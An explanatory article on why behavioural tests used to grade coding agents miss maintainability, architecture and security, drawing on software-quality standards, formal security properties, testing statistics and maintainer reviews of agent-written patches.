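# Maintainability, architecture and security as software requirements that tests cannot express

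## Software quality and the use of tests as graders

Software quality is the set of properties that make a program fit to use and worth keeping. These include correct results, speed, resistance to attack and how easily a programmer can change the program later. Programmers check that results are correct mainly by testing. A behavioural test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what the test's author expected. A test suite is a collection of such tests that a computer can run in one go.

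Researchers now also use test suites to grade coding agents. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that reads and edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. Researchers need to decide whether an agent has succeeded when they train it and when they compare agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. The grader, which makes this decision, is usually a test suite.

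A program can pass all its tests and still lack qualities its owners need. Maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can understand and change code later. Architecture is the division of a system into parts and the rules about which parts may depend on which others. Security suffers from vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner forbids. Because passing tests does not guarantee these qualities, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, treats correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately and never combines them into one score.

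### How a test suite grades a coding agent

The benchmark SWE-bench set the standard for using tests to grade work on whole software projects, according to *SETA* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents. The agent receives a copy of a real project and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone filed for that project, and edits the files to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards, along with tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks for which it gets credit.

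*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), in which agents write a program and then repeatedly extend it, sorts its hidden tests into four kinds. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows, error tests cover failures such as bad input, functionality tests cover the remaining cases, and regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier stages. All of them test the program through its command line or web interface, without inspecting its source files.

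Scores on the older benchmarks are nearly at the maximum. Kadam reports that the leading system scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, as of 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using that benchmark in February because its tasks increasingly appeared in models' training data. When almost every agent passes, a pass no longer helps anyone choose between two pieces of code.

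The same verdict serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards become more likely. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how the supply of test-graded tasks grew. SWE-Gym turned real issues into training tasks with runnable code, R2E-Gym generated tasks and tests automatically, and SWE-smith produced tens of thousands of tasks by planting artificial bugs in real projects. DeNovoSWE later moved to tasks in which a model must write an entire code base from a written specification.

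A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), shows what the reward carries and what it leaves out. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a system that uses GRPO with rewards from running tests and no other judge. The model attempts one task many times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against its group. In the usual form, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

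Suppose the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and 16 of 64 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. A clean three-line fix and one full of copied code both get +1.73 if they pass.

This arrangement is appealing largely for practical reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes a training run that uses batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 tasks, and computes every reward from compilation and test results without human annotation. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 170 hours for a single batch. Tests are also repeatable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes them among rewards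 that are deterministic and independent of any model, whereas a learned evaluator can drift as models change. A failed test is also less open to dispute than a reviewer's complaint that a function is hard to follow, because anyone can rerun the input and see the wrong output.

Masud and colleagues list repairing issues in whole projects among the tasks where running the tests takes a lot of computation. Some researchers have replaced the test run with a measure of how closely the agent's edit resembles the human one. Masud and colleagues still advise making test results the main reward wherever a project has tests.

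A test suite can also misjudge the behaviour it is meant to check. *CodeMidas* cites EvalPlus, whose larger suites exposed incorrect programs that the original tests had passed, and PatchDiff, which documents incorrect edits that SWE-bench's tests accepted. Some suites also reject correct work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one defence, which is to keep some tests private so that code that passes the public tests must then pass tests the model could not access.

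Better tests can repair such faults, but they do not measure maintainability, and good test-writing practice even makes tests less sensitive to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes screening training tasks with models that checked, among other things, whether the tests "permit equivalent correct implementations". This requirement is fair, since a test that rejects a correct program for its internal layout penalises the agent for a choice the task left open. But a suite that meets it has to accept bad layouts as well as good ones, and no behavioural test can distinguish two programs that behave alike. People can distinguish them by reading the code. Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers routinely remove redundant methods from agents' work.

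### Functional requirements and the other eight

A functional requirement specifies what a program should do, such as which fee to charge for which parcel. Engineers call all other requirements quality requirements, or non-functional requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 provides the usual vocabulary for both, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it without changes in *Systems and Software Engineering*. The standard's product quality model has nine characteristics and lists the groups of people whose work or concerns each one strongly affects.

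| Characteristic | What the product can do | Primary users | Maintainers | Other stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Provide functions that meet stated and implied needs | yes | – | yes |
| Performance efficiency | Work within limits of time and resources | yes | yes | yes |
| Compatibility | Exchange information and share an environment with other products | yes | yes | – |
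| Interaction capability | Let users complete tasks through its interface | yes | – | yes |
| Reliability | Keep working for a given period without failures | yes | yes | yes |
| Security | Protect data and defend against attack | yes | yes | yes |
| Maintainability | Accept changes from its maintainers effectively and efficiently | – | yes | – |
| Flexibility | Adapt to new requirements, uses or environments | yes | yes | yes |
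| Safety | Avoid endangering life, health, property or the environment | yes | yes | yes |

Behavioural tests most naturally check functional suitability, but they can also check parts of performance and reliability by timing a program, flooding it with requests or cutting its network connection.

Maintainability is the only characteristic in the table with no mark under primary users. A behavioural test supplies an input and reads an output, as a user would, so it misses anything a user would not notice at the time. It therefore does not detect that code is hard to change, even though the same user may wait months for a feature as a result. The standard divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Architecture has no row of its own and enters mostly through modularity, the capability to keep a change in one component from affecting the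 others. Modifiability requires that a change introduce no new defects and not reduce existing quality, so a measurement should not count a quick edit that breaks something as an easy change.

Security has a mark in every column, but tests miss security problems for a different reason. The standard defines functional suitability in terms of the needs of intended users, while its definition of security includes malicious actors. An attacker looks for inputs that the test's author did not think of. Once somebody has described an attack, a programmer can write a test that carries it out, so testers can narrow this gap.

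### Programs change after they pass

People care how source code is written largely because most useful programs stay in service and keep changing. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs from the late 1960s, made this the first of his laws of software evolution. In *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (1980), which draws on observations of about eight programs, Lehman held that a program in use either keeps changing or becomes progressively less useful. His law of increasing complexity adds that the structure of a changing program deteriorates unless someone works to maintain it.

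Lehman attributed the decay to the goals people set when they commission a change. They name goals with immediate or measurable benefits, such as performance, cost and a completion date. They rarely include maintaining the structure, because this only prevents deterioration and brings no visible benefit. "Structure, being excluded from stated project objectives, will inevitably suffer", he wrote. His explanation applies closely to automated graders, because a test suite used as a grader also states objectives that leave out structure.

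Calling Lehman's regularities "laws" overstates the evidence for them. Critics objected that the regularities might be specific to IBM, to one operating system or to the technology of the 1970s, and that there were too few data for statistical significance. Lehman answered these objections in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, but he conceded that he had at most about twenty data points and had chosen the word partly on a strong intuition. He also limited the laws to programs that solve a problem in the real world. They are best read as tendencies reported by an experienced observer, with a plausible mechanism to explain them.

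Parnas (1994), in *Software Aging*, argued that programs age even though they are mathematical objects and mathematics does not decay. A program can age through lack of movement. The first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want it. A program can also age through what he called "ignorant surgery", when people who do not understand the original design keep changing it until nobody understands the program. Code also grows, because adding new code is easier than modifying old code, and changes that once affected one or two places eventually affect many. His remedy was to estimate which things are likely to change and confine each of them to a small amount of code.

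Technical debt, the best-known name for the consequences of neglecting code quality, now means extra future work caused by earlier design shortcuts. The idea comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managing cash investments. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. In his comparison, a little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite, and every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" is interest. He wrote that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, but that too much of it makes a program impossible to master.

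### Two shipping-fee calculators

An online shop charges $5 to ship parcels of up to 1 kg, $9 for heavier ones up to 5 kg, and $15 for anything above that. The basket page, checkout, invoice and refund form all need this fee. One version of the program keeps the rule in a single table, where all four parts look it up. Another version has a separate copy of the rule in each part. Both versions pass all twelve of the shop's tests, which check that each part gives fees of $5, $9 and $15 for parcels of 0.5, 3 and 10 kg.

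Then the carrier lowers the limit of the middle band from 5 kg to 4 kg. In the table version, the programmer changes one number. The copied version needs four edits, and the programmer has to know that there are four. If she misses the refund form, a customer who returns a 4.5 kg parcel has paid $15 for shipping but gets $9 back. The twelve tests still pass, because none of them uses a weight between 4 and 5 kg.

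A thirteenth test, a refund on a 4.5 kg parcel, would now expose the bug. Before the carrier changed its rule, the expected result of the same test would have been $9, and both versions would have passed. The copied version had no bug then, but it was harder to change, meaning that a later modification would involve more time, edits, failures or (for an agent) tokens of processed text.

Some changes are easier to make in the copied version. If the shop decided to change the limit for refunds alone, the copied version would need one edit in one obvious place, while the table version would need a second table or an exception. Parnas wrote that designers cannot make everything equally easy to change and must estimate which changes are probable. Maintainability therefore depends partly on which changes are needed later, and a measure of it depends on which changes the measurer expects. The consequences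 of a design choice also grow with the program. Orlanski and colleagues give the example of a code-search tool built on text patterns, which works until its specification requires matching by the structure of the code. The whole architecture then needs rewriting.

A benchmark with the original twelve tests would count both calculators as solved, and a training run would reward both equally. The question is which requirements a test suite misses in this way and what could check them instead. Candidates include expert review, automated inspection of the source code, measures of the dependencies between parts, records of the effort the next change took, and tests that carry out attacks. Most of these are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of a quality nobody can measure directly.

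## Why a test of behaviour cannot state these requirements

No extra test could have distinguished the two shipping-fee calculators before the carrier changed its limit, because both gave the same fee for every weight. With a vulnerability, some input would expose it, but that input is hard to find. These are different obstacles and need different remedies, although people often describe both by saying that tests cannot express the requirements.

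### Programs that behave alike get the same verdict

Let *P*(*x*) be everything a behavioural test records when program *P* runs on input *x*. If *P*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) for every possible *x*, then *P* and *Q* get the same result on every test in any suite, however large. Even if *P* is much easier to change than *Q*, no suite can detect the difference.

A test that checks only returned values cannot distinguish a fast program from a slow one. Tests can also measure running time and memory use, but recording more about a run does not make maintainability testable. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, normally discards comments and the names of local variables. Two source files, one with clear names and one with random letters, can therefore produce identical instructions, and no measurement of the running program could show which file it came from.

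*Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for the maintainability of agents' edits, includes a task in which an agent has to extend a function called `add` to more numeric types over three steps, until it supports four. The code base calls `add` in many places, and the agent must not change those calls. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies add correctly and pass every unit test, as a single general definition would.

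Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, turned the equal-behaviour argument into a bound. Let *B* be the set of programs that behave exactly like a correct reference program, and let *G* be the programs in *B* that the user would also accept for their structure. For any set of tests *D* taken from the reference program's behaviour,

P(*G* | *D*) ≤ P(*G*) / P(*B*).

Such tests never reject a program in *B*, so at best they reject every program outside it. If 40% of an agent's attempts behave correctly and 10% are both correct and well structured, then 25% of the attempts that pass a perfect suite will be well structured. The suite raises the share from 10% to 25% by removing incorrect programs, but it cannot raise it further because it does not separate well-structured correct programs from the other correct ones.

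The bound assumes that tests filter candidate programs. This assumption fits a grader that accepts or rejects finished code better than it fits an agent that reads the tests before writing. Golatkar and colleagues stress that prompting a model with more information does not filter its outputs in this way, so they also ran experiments. Four models wrote programs from a task description, either alone or with extra material about the program's behaviour or structure. The structural material included lists of modules and function signatures (a function's name, inputs and output type).

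The researchers measured code quality partly by erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly a function's number of decision points plus one. On SlopCodeBench, function signatures lowered erosion from 0.66 to 0.56, while behavioural material raised it to as much as 0.73. On a second benchmark, SDDBench, signatures lowered it from 0.41 to 0.24, and behavioural material raised it to at most 0.43. The signatures came from finished reference programs, so the agents received a design that somebody had already worked out. The results show that agents can follow a good design, but provide no evidence that behavioural descriptions lead them to one.

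### A million passing tests and one bad input

Many security requirements have the form "for every input, the program does not produce a forbidden result". One failing test shows that a program violates such a requirement, but passing tests show that it meets the requirement only if they cover every input, which is possible for very small programs. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A function that takes two has 2⁶⁴, and trying them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. Most programs accept files or long sequences of requests, which allow far more possibilities.

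Testers therefore sample. Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random, and the program fails on each with probability *p*. The chance of observing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean results at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30, but warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

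A million clean tests thus limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million. Now suppose a program skips its password check whenever a 32-bit field contains one particular value. The probability that a million random tests include that value is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02%. The tester will almost certainly find nothing. The bound remains correct, because the true failure rate is about 13,000 times lower than 3 in a million, but anyone who knows the value can still log in without a password. A 95% chance of finding the flaw would take about 12.9 billion tests, or roughly five months at a thousand tests per second.

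Numbers like these are a problem even when nobody is attacking the software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded at NASA that statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Engineers need far fewer measurements to test a bridge. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, cites John Rushby's explanation that a physical structure behaves continuously, so a few critical points reveal a lot about the points between them, while a program can behave correctly on one input and completely differently on the next.

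The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, so it does not hold against an attacker, who can choose inputs deliberately. An attacker who finds the special value in the source code will succeed on the first attempt, however rare that value is among random inputs.

Security engineers contrast "Murphy's computer" with "Satan's computer". Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, explained in his foreword to *Security Engineering* that a reliable program has to withstand random faults (Murphy's computer), while a secure one has to withstand an intelligent opponent who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time (Satan's computer). The second phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about the exchanges of messages that computers use to verify each other's identity. These exchanges involve only about two to five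 messages, yet a flaw in one published design went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

Anderson and Needham also describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing linked the encrypted PIN to the account number, so a criminal was able to write somebody else's account number onto his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. Tests checking that a correct PIN works and a wrong one fails would have passed. A test with an altered account number would have exposed the flaw, but only if someone had thought to try it.

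In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier on Security), Schneier compares functional testing to checking that a safe opens with the right combination, which doesn't show that a safecracker can't open it. He adds that no amount of general beta testing will reveal a security flaw. This claim is too strong if it includes testers who deliberately attack a product, since they do find flaws, but it is a fair warning about relying on customers who use the product as intended.

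### Policies that compare one run with another

The password example has a convenient feature: the run that logs somebody in without a password is itself the violation. Researchers have a precise account of requirements like this. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of program states and a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. A safety property is a property that prohibits some "bad thing". If an execution σ violates a safety property *S*, there must be a point *i* after which no continuation β can repair the damage:

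σ ∉ *S* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every β, σ[..*i*]β ∉ *S*,

where σ[..*i*] is the execution up to point *i*. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a safety property. A tester who observes a read followed by a write can stop the run there, because nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. No finite run can refute a liveness property, because the reply might still arrive after the tester stops watching. Testers usually impose a time limit instead, but a test that a reply arrives within 30 seconds checks a safety property.

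Some security policies fit neither description, because no single execution satisfies or violates them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses noninterference, the policy that the actions of users with secret access must not affect what other users can observe. Whether one execution is acceptable depends on what the program does in others. The paper defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions, where each inner set represents the complete behaviour of one system. A hyperproperty therefore specifies which systems are permitted.

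*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) gives an example of a leak that a tester cannot detect from a single run. The function `isLarge` takes a public number and a secret number and returns 1 if the secret is greater than 2, and 0 otherwise. A run with a public input of 0 and a secret of 3 returns 1, which is a legitimate output. A run with the same public input and a secret of 1 returns 0. Comparing the two runs reveals the leak, because only the secret changed and the public output changed with it.

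If the specification gave one correct output for every public input, an ordinary test could catch this leak, because one of the two outputs would be wrong. The policy adds a constraint when the specification allows more than one output, as it often does for error messages, search rankings or response times.

Running the program twice makes much of the missing check possible. The programmer writes a wrapper that takes one public input and two secrets, calls the function once with each secret and fails if the outputs differ. A single ordinary test then fails on the inputs (0, 1, 3). Clarkson and Schneider generalised this technique, which is called self-composition. They call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if at most *k* finite executions are always enough to demonstrate a violation, and they proved that every *k*-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds to an ordinary safety property of *k*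 copies of that system running side by side. Versions of noninterference that two runs can refute therefore need two copies.

The wrapper compares only what its author chose to compare. If the function returns the same number for both secrets but takes longer for one of them, the test passes even though the running time leaks the secret. The test also tries only a sample of the possible pairs of secrets, so the calculation for the 32-bit password flaw applies here too.

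For other policies, no fixed number of copies is enough. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. It satisfies the policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates this policy, even though the first system could produce all the same runs. If a tester sets the secret to 1 and gets the output 1 ten times in a row, the system may still satisfy the policy, because the eleventh run might output 0. No finite number of runs can strictly refute the policy, although a thousand identical outputs would be strong statistical evidence of a violation if the tester knew how often the safe system produces each value.

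### Maintainability as expected cost over future changes

Reading the source code gets around the problem of equal behaviour, since it exposes the copied functions that tests miss. It doesn't settle how maintainable the code is, because this depends on what people will later ask for. Let *c* stand for a possible future change, p(*c*) for the probability that somebody will request it, and *K*(*P*, *c*) for the cost of making that change to program *P*. The expected change cost of the program is

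*M*(*P*) = Σ p(*c*) · *K*(*P*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all possible changes. A more maintainable program has a lower *M*. When a grader judges the code, nobody knows p(*c*).

The `add` function shows how much can depend on these probabilities. Suppose the next request will be one of two changes. Logging every addition takes one edit in the general definition and four in the copied version. Giving one numeric type its own rounding rule takes one edit in the copied version, but three in the general definition, because the programmer has to create an exception. If *q* is the probability of the logging request, the expected costs are

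general definition: *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*

copied version: 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*.

The general definition takes less work if *q* is above 0.4, and the copied version takes less if *q* is below 0.4. A reviewer who expects *q* to be 0.7 and one who expects 0.2 will rank the two programs in opposite orders, even if they agree on every fact about the code.

The costs are also uncertain because they depend on who makes the change. The person who wrote a program can often change it faster than a stranger can. Real programs also go through many changes, and each one alters the code that the next one starts from. For a script that its owner will run once and delete, *M* is close to zero whatever the code looks like.

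Maintainability is still more than a matter of taste. Some designs take at least as much work to modify as their alternatives under every plausible change, so the ranking doesn't depend on how likely each change is. For example, a misleading variable name or a block of unused code almost never makes a later edit easier. Reviewers can criticise such things with confidence without predicting future changes. They should disagree most over choices like the two versions of `add`, where each design makes a different change easier.

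Maintainability differs from security because judging it requires information about the future that the grader does not have. The password flaw is already present when the grader runs the tests, so a grader with unlimited time could find it, but even that grader could not know which features customers will want next year.

### Structural checks inside a test suite

A test suite can check a program's structure, because a test can contain any code, including code that reads the program's source files. Such a test can fail if the same ten lines appear twice or, as with automated architecture rules, if one module depends on another that it should not use. *Needle in the Repo* combines functional and structural checks for each of its tasks. Structural checks can give different verdicts on two programs with identical behaviour, so the equal-behaviour argument covers only checks that run the program.

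The drawback of this solution is that the author must decide in advance which structures are acceptable. A check that forbids duplicate definitions of `add` rejects the copied version even where the rounding request is the more likely one. It might also reject a sound design that its author did not think of, an unfairness that writers of behavioural tests try to avoid.

A test that calls an internal function by name imposes some structure on a program, because it fails if the function does not exist. But the test can still pass if the rest of the program never calls that function, or if another part keeps its own copy of the rule that the function implements.

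Testing a program's components directly can take far fewer tests than testing the whole program. Golatkar and colleagues analyse a chain of *n* components, each of which combines one input bit with one bit from the previous component. In their worst case, each wrong program differs from the right one on a single input, and a tester needs 2ⁿ tests of the whole chain to be certain it is correct. If the tester can inspect each component directly, 4*n* tests are enough. For 20 components, that is 80 tests instead of 1,048,576. The researchers built this extreme example for a proof, but it shows why knowing a program's structure helps a tester even when the aim is only to check the program's behaviour.

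### Property-based testing and fuzzing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general rule instead of a list of expected outputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. One such rule is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Golatkar and colleagues point out that a rule like this covers infinitely many cases. A programmer can therefore write "no input gives access without a valid password" exactly as intended. But the tool tries only a finite number of inputs, so a clean result shows only that none of those inputs broke the rule.

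The rule can also relate two runs. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, used QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool, to look for leaks in designs for machines that keep secret and public data apart. QuickCheck generated random programs for these machines and searched for violations of noninterference. The researchers found it critical to generate the programs carefully and to state the policy in a form that tests could easily refute. They used the counterexamples to correct the designs before attempting proofs, to waste less time trying to prove something false.

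Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes, memory errors or other signs of trouble. Many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches and vary the inputs that reach new parts, so they can find some flaws much sooner than blind sampling would. The rule of three does not apply directly to such a search, because each input depends on the earlier ones.

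Böhme has tried to replace it with methods from ecology. A biologist who catches many species only once should expect to find more, and the same reasoning applies to a fuzzer looking for new paths through a program. If the fuzzer has run *n* inputs and *f*₁ paths were each taken by only one of them, the estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is *f*₁/*n*. With 20 such paths after 10 million inputs, the estimate is 2 in a million. If the fuzzer has found no errors so far, *f*₁/*n* is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. In an example from *STADS* (2018), where Böhme introduced the method, a fuzzer that had run for 100 hours needed about 50 million inputs to find the next new path.

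Testers could use such estimates to decide when to stop. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers relied on experience. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical that statistics can help. It argues that two crashes may come from the same vulnerability and that program outputs do not meet the independence assumptions behind such methods. It concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain.

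Böhme estimates the chance that a fuzzer already in use will discover something with its next input. A low chance can show that further fuzzing is a poor use of time, but it doesn't limit what an attacker with a different method might find. Böhme also notes that the guarantees cover only the kinds of flaw that the accompanying check can recognise. A tool that detects memory errors will not detect a user gaining an administrator's rights, even if one of the fuzzer's inputs causes it.

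### Tests of a later task

A benchmark can also include a follow-on task, in which an agent has to extend code that an agent wrote earlier and ordinary behavioural tests check the result. If poor design in the earlier code causes the second agent to break something, these tests can reveal a weakness that the first tests missed.

A follow-on task measures part of *K*(*P*, *c*) for one change *c*. The average over several tasks estimates *M*(*P*) to the extent that the tasks resemble what real users will request. The equal-behaviour argument still holds, because the later tests evaluate the program that exists after the change. Their results also depend on the agent that made the change, which may be skilled enough to cope with bad code.

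Pass rates alone can miss the extra work that duplication causes. In the `add` task, agents could add another copy at each step and pass the tests every time. A benchmark that also recorded edits or tokens might have detected the extra work, but only if it included a change that took more work because of the copies.

### Which version of the claim survives

If two programs behave alike, a test that only runs the finished program cannot show which is easier to change. Such a test therefore cannot express requirements for maintainability, or for the parts of architecture that leave behaviour unchanged. Better tests will not remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of a behavioural test. Structural checks and follow-on tasks are not subject to it, but they can only estimate the effort of future changes, which depends on requests that are not yet known.

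Programmers can express many security policies as tests, including some that compare two runs. A single failed test shows that the program violates the policy, but passing tests show that it complies only if they cover every relevant case, and an attacker needs only one case that they left out. Programmers cannot write such tests for policies whose violation no finite set of runs can reveal, such as the rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on a secret.

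## What expert reviewers find in code that passes its tests

Software projects have long relied on people to judge what tests miss. To change a shared project, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. One of the project's maintainers reads it and either merges the changes or asks for more work. Researchers can check a test suite the same way, by showing maintainers agent-written code that passed the tests and counting how much of it they would merge.

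### A small review of large changes

In an early study, *Research Update* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR had an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one pull request for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

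Only 4 of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One also got part of the core functionality wrong. In what they called a rough and subjective estimate, the researchers said a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

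One task asked for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji, which can consist of several characters. The agent's function passed all 26 test cases and did the same job as the human-written one. But it didn't use a counting function the library already had, and it added redundant type checks. The researchers estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes.

Reviewers accepted none of the four test-passing pull requests, but this is weak evidence about test-passing code in general. The result is compatible at 95% confidence with an acceptance rate of up to 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53, using the formula behind the rule of three). METR also warns that both projects have very high standards for documentation and style, unlike many other projects. The reviewers were METR staff who did not maintain either project.

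### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

The same organisation ran a larger review in March 2026, this time with four maintainers of Python projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The researchers used the failures to check whether the tests reject good work, and found a valid patch among them for only one of 27 issues.

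The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The researchers did not reveal who wrote each patch, though a maintainer might have recognised an old one or guessed from the style. The researchers made two choices that favoured the agents. They asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write any, and they removed leftover debugging files.

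The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The researchers treated this figure as the best score that anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = share of issues with an accepted patch / 0.68.

The researchers counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of the issues and the maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions raises the 34% to 50%, which shrinks the gap between the two rates from 26 percentage points to 10. Across the five models studied, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The researchers concluded that, even allowing for this noise, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjusted gap was widest for pytest, at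 43 points, and narrowest for scikit-learn, at 18.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they accept bad patches with probability *f*. If *g* is the share of test-passing patches that are good, the share they accept is

*A* = 0.68*g* + *f*(1 − *g*).

If *A* is 0.34, then *g* is 0.50 when *f* is zero but 0.41 when *f* is 0.1, so the adjustment makes the agents look better than they are when *f* is 0.1. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. The published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

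People and agents also worked under different conditions. The human patches were final versions, and developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The researchers therefore do not claim that agents cannot pass review, and expect better prompting would fix many of the faults.

### How far reviewers disagree

Each human patch that failed review had previously been accepted by someone at the same project. The March 2026 study cannot separate the possible reasons for the different verdicts. Maintainers may have different tastes or expect different future changes, and a project's standards may have changed since it merged the patch. The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change, because the researchers had restored each project to an old state. The study does not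 directly measure how often two reviewers agree, because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them.

Besides accepting or rejecting each patch, the maintainers estimated how close it was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them reached 80% or more, which suggests that the maintainers' objections to them were mostly small. To test whether small objections also explained the agents' results, the researchers counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so small objections do not explain most of the gap.

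### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it did not resolve the issue correctly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults in behaviour that a more thorough test suite could have caught, so the 24-point gap combines incomplete tests with qualities that tests cannot express. The gap also does not show how many patches had poor structure, because a patch that a maintainer rejected for a bug may also have been badly written.

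The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got far more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its patches that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on that acceptance rate, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

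Of the patches under review, 61 from OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests, compared with 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark would therefore have scored the three models almost equally, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field when released, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed it.

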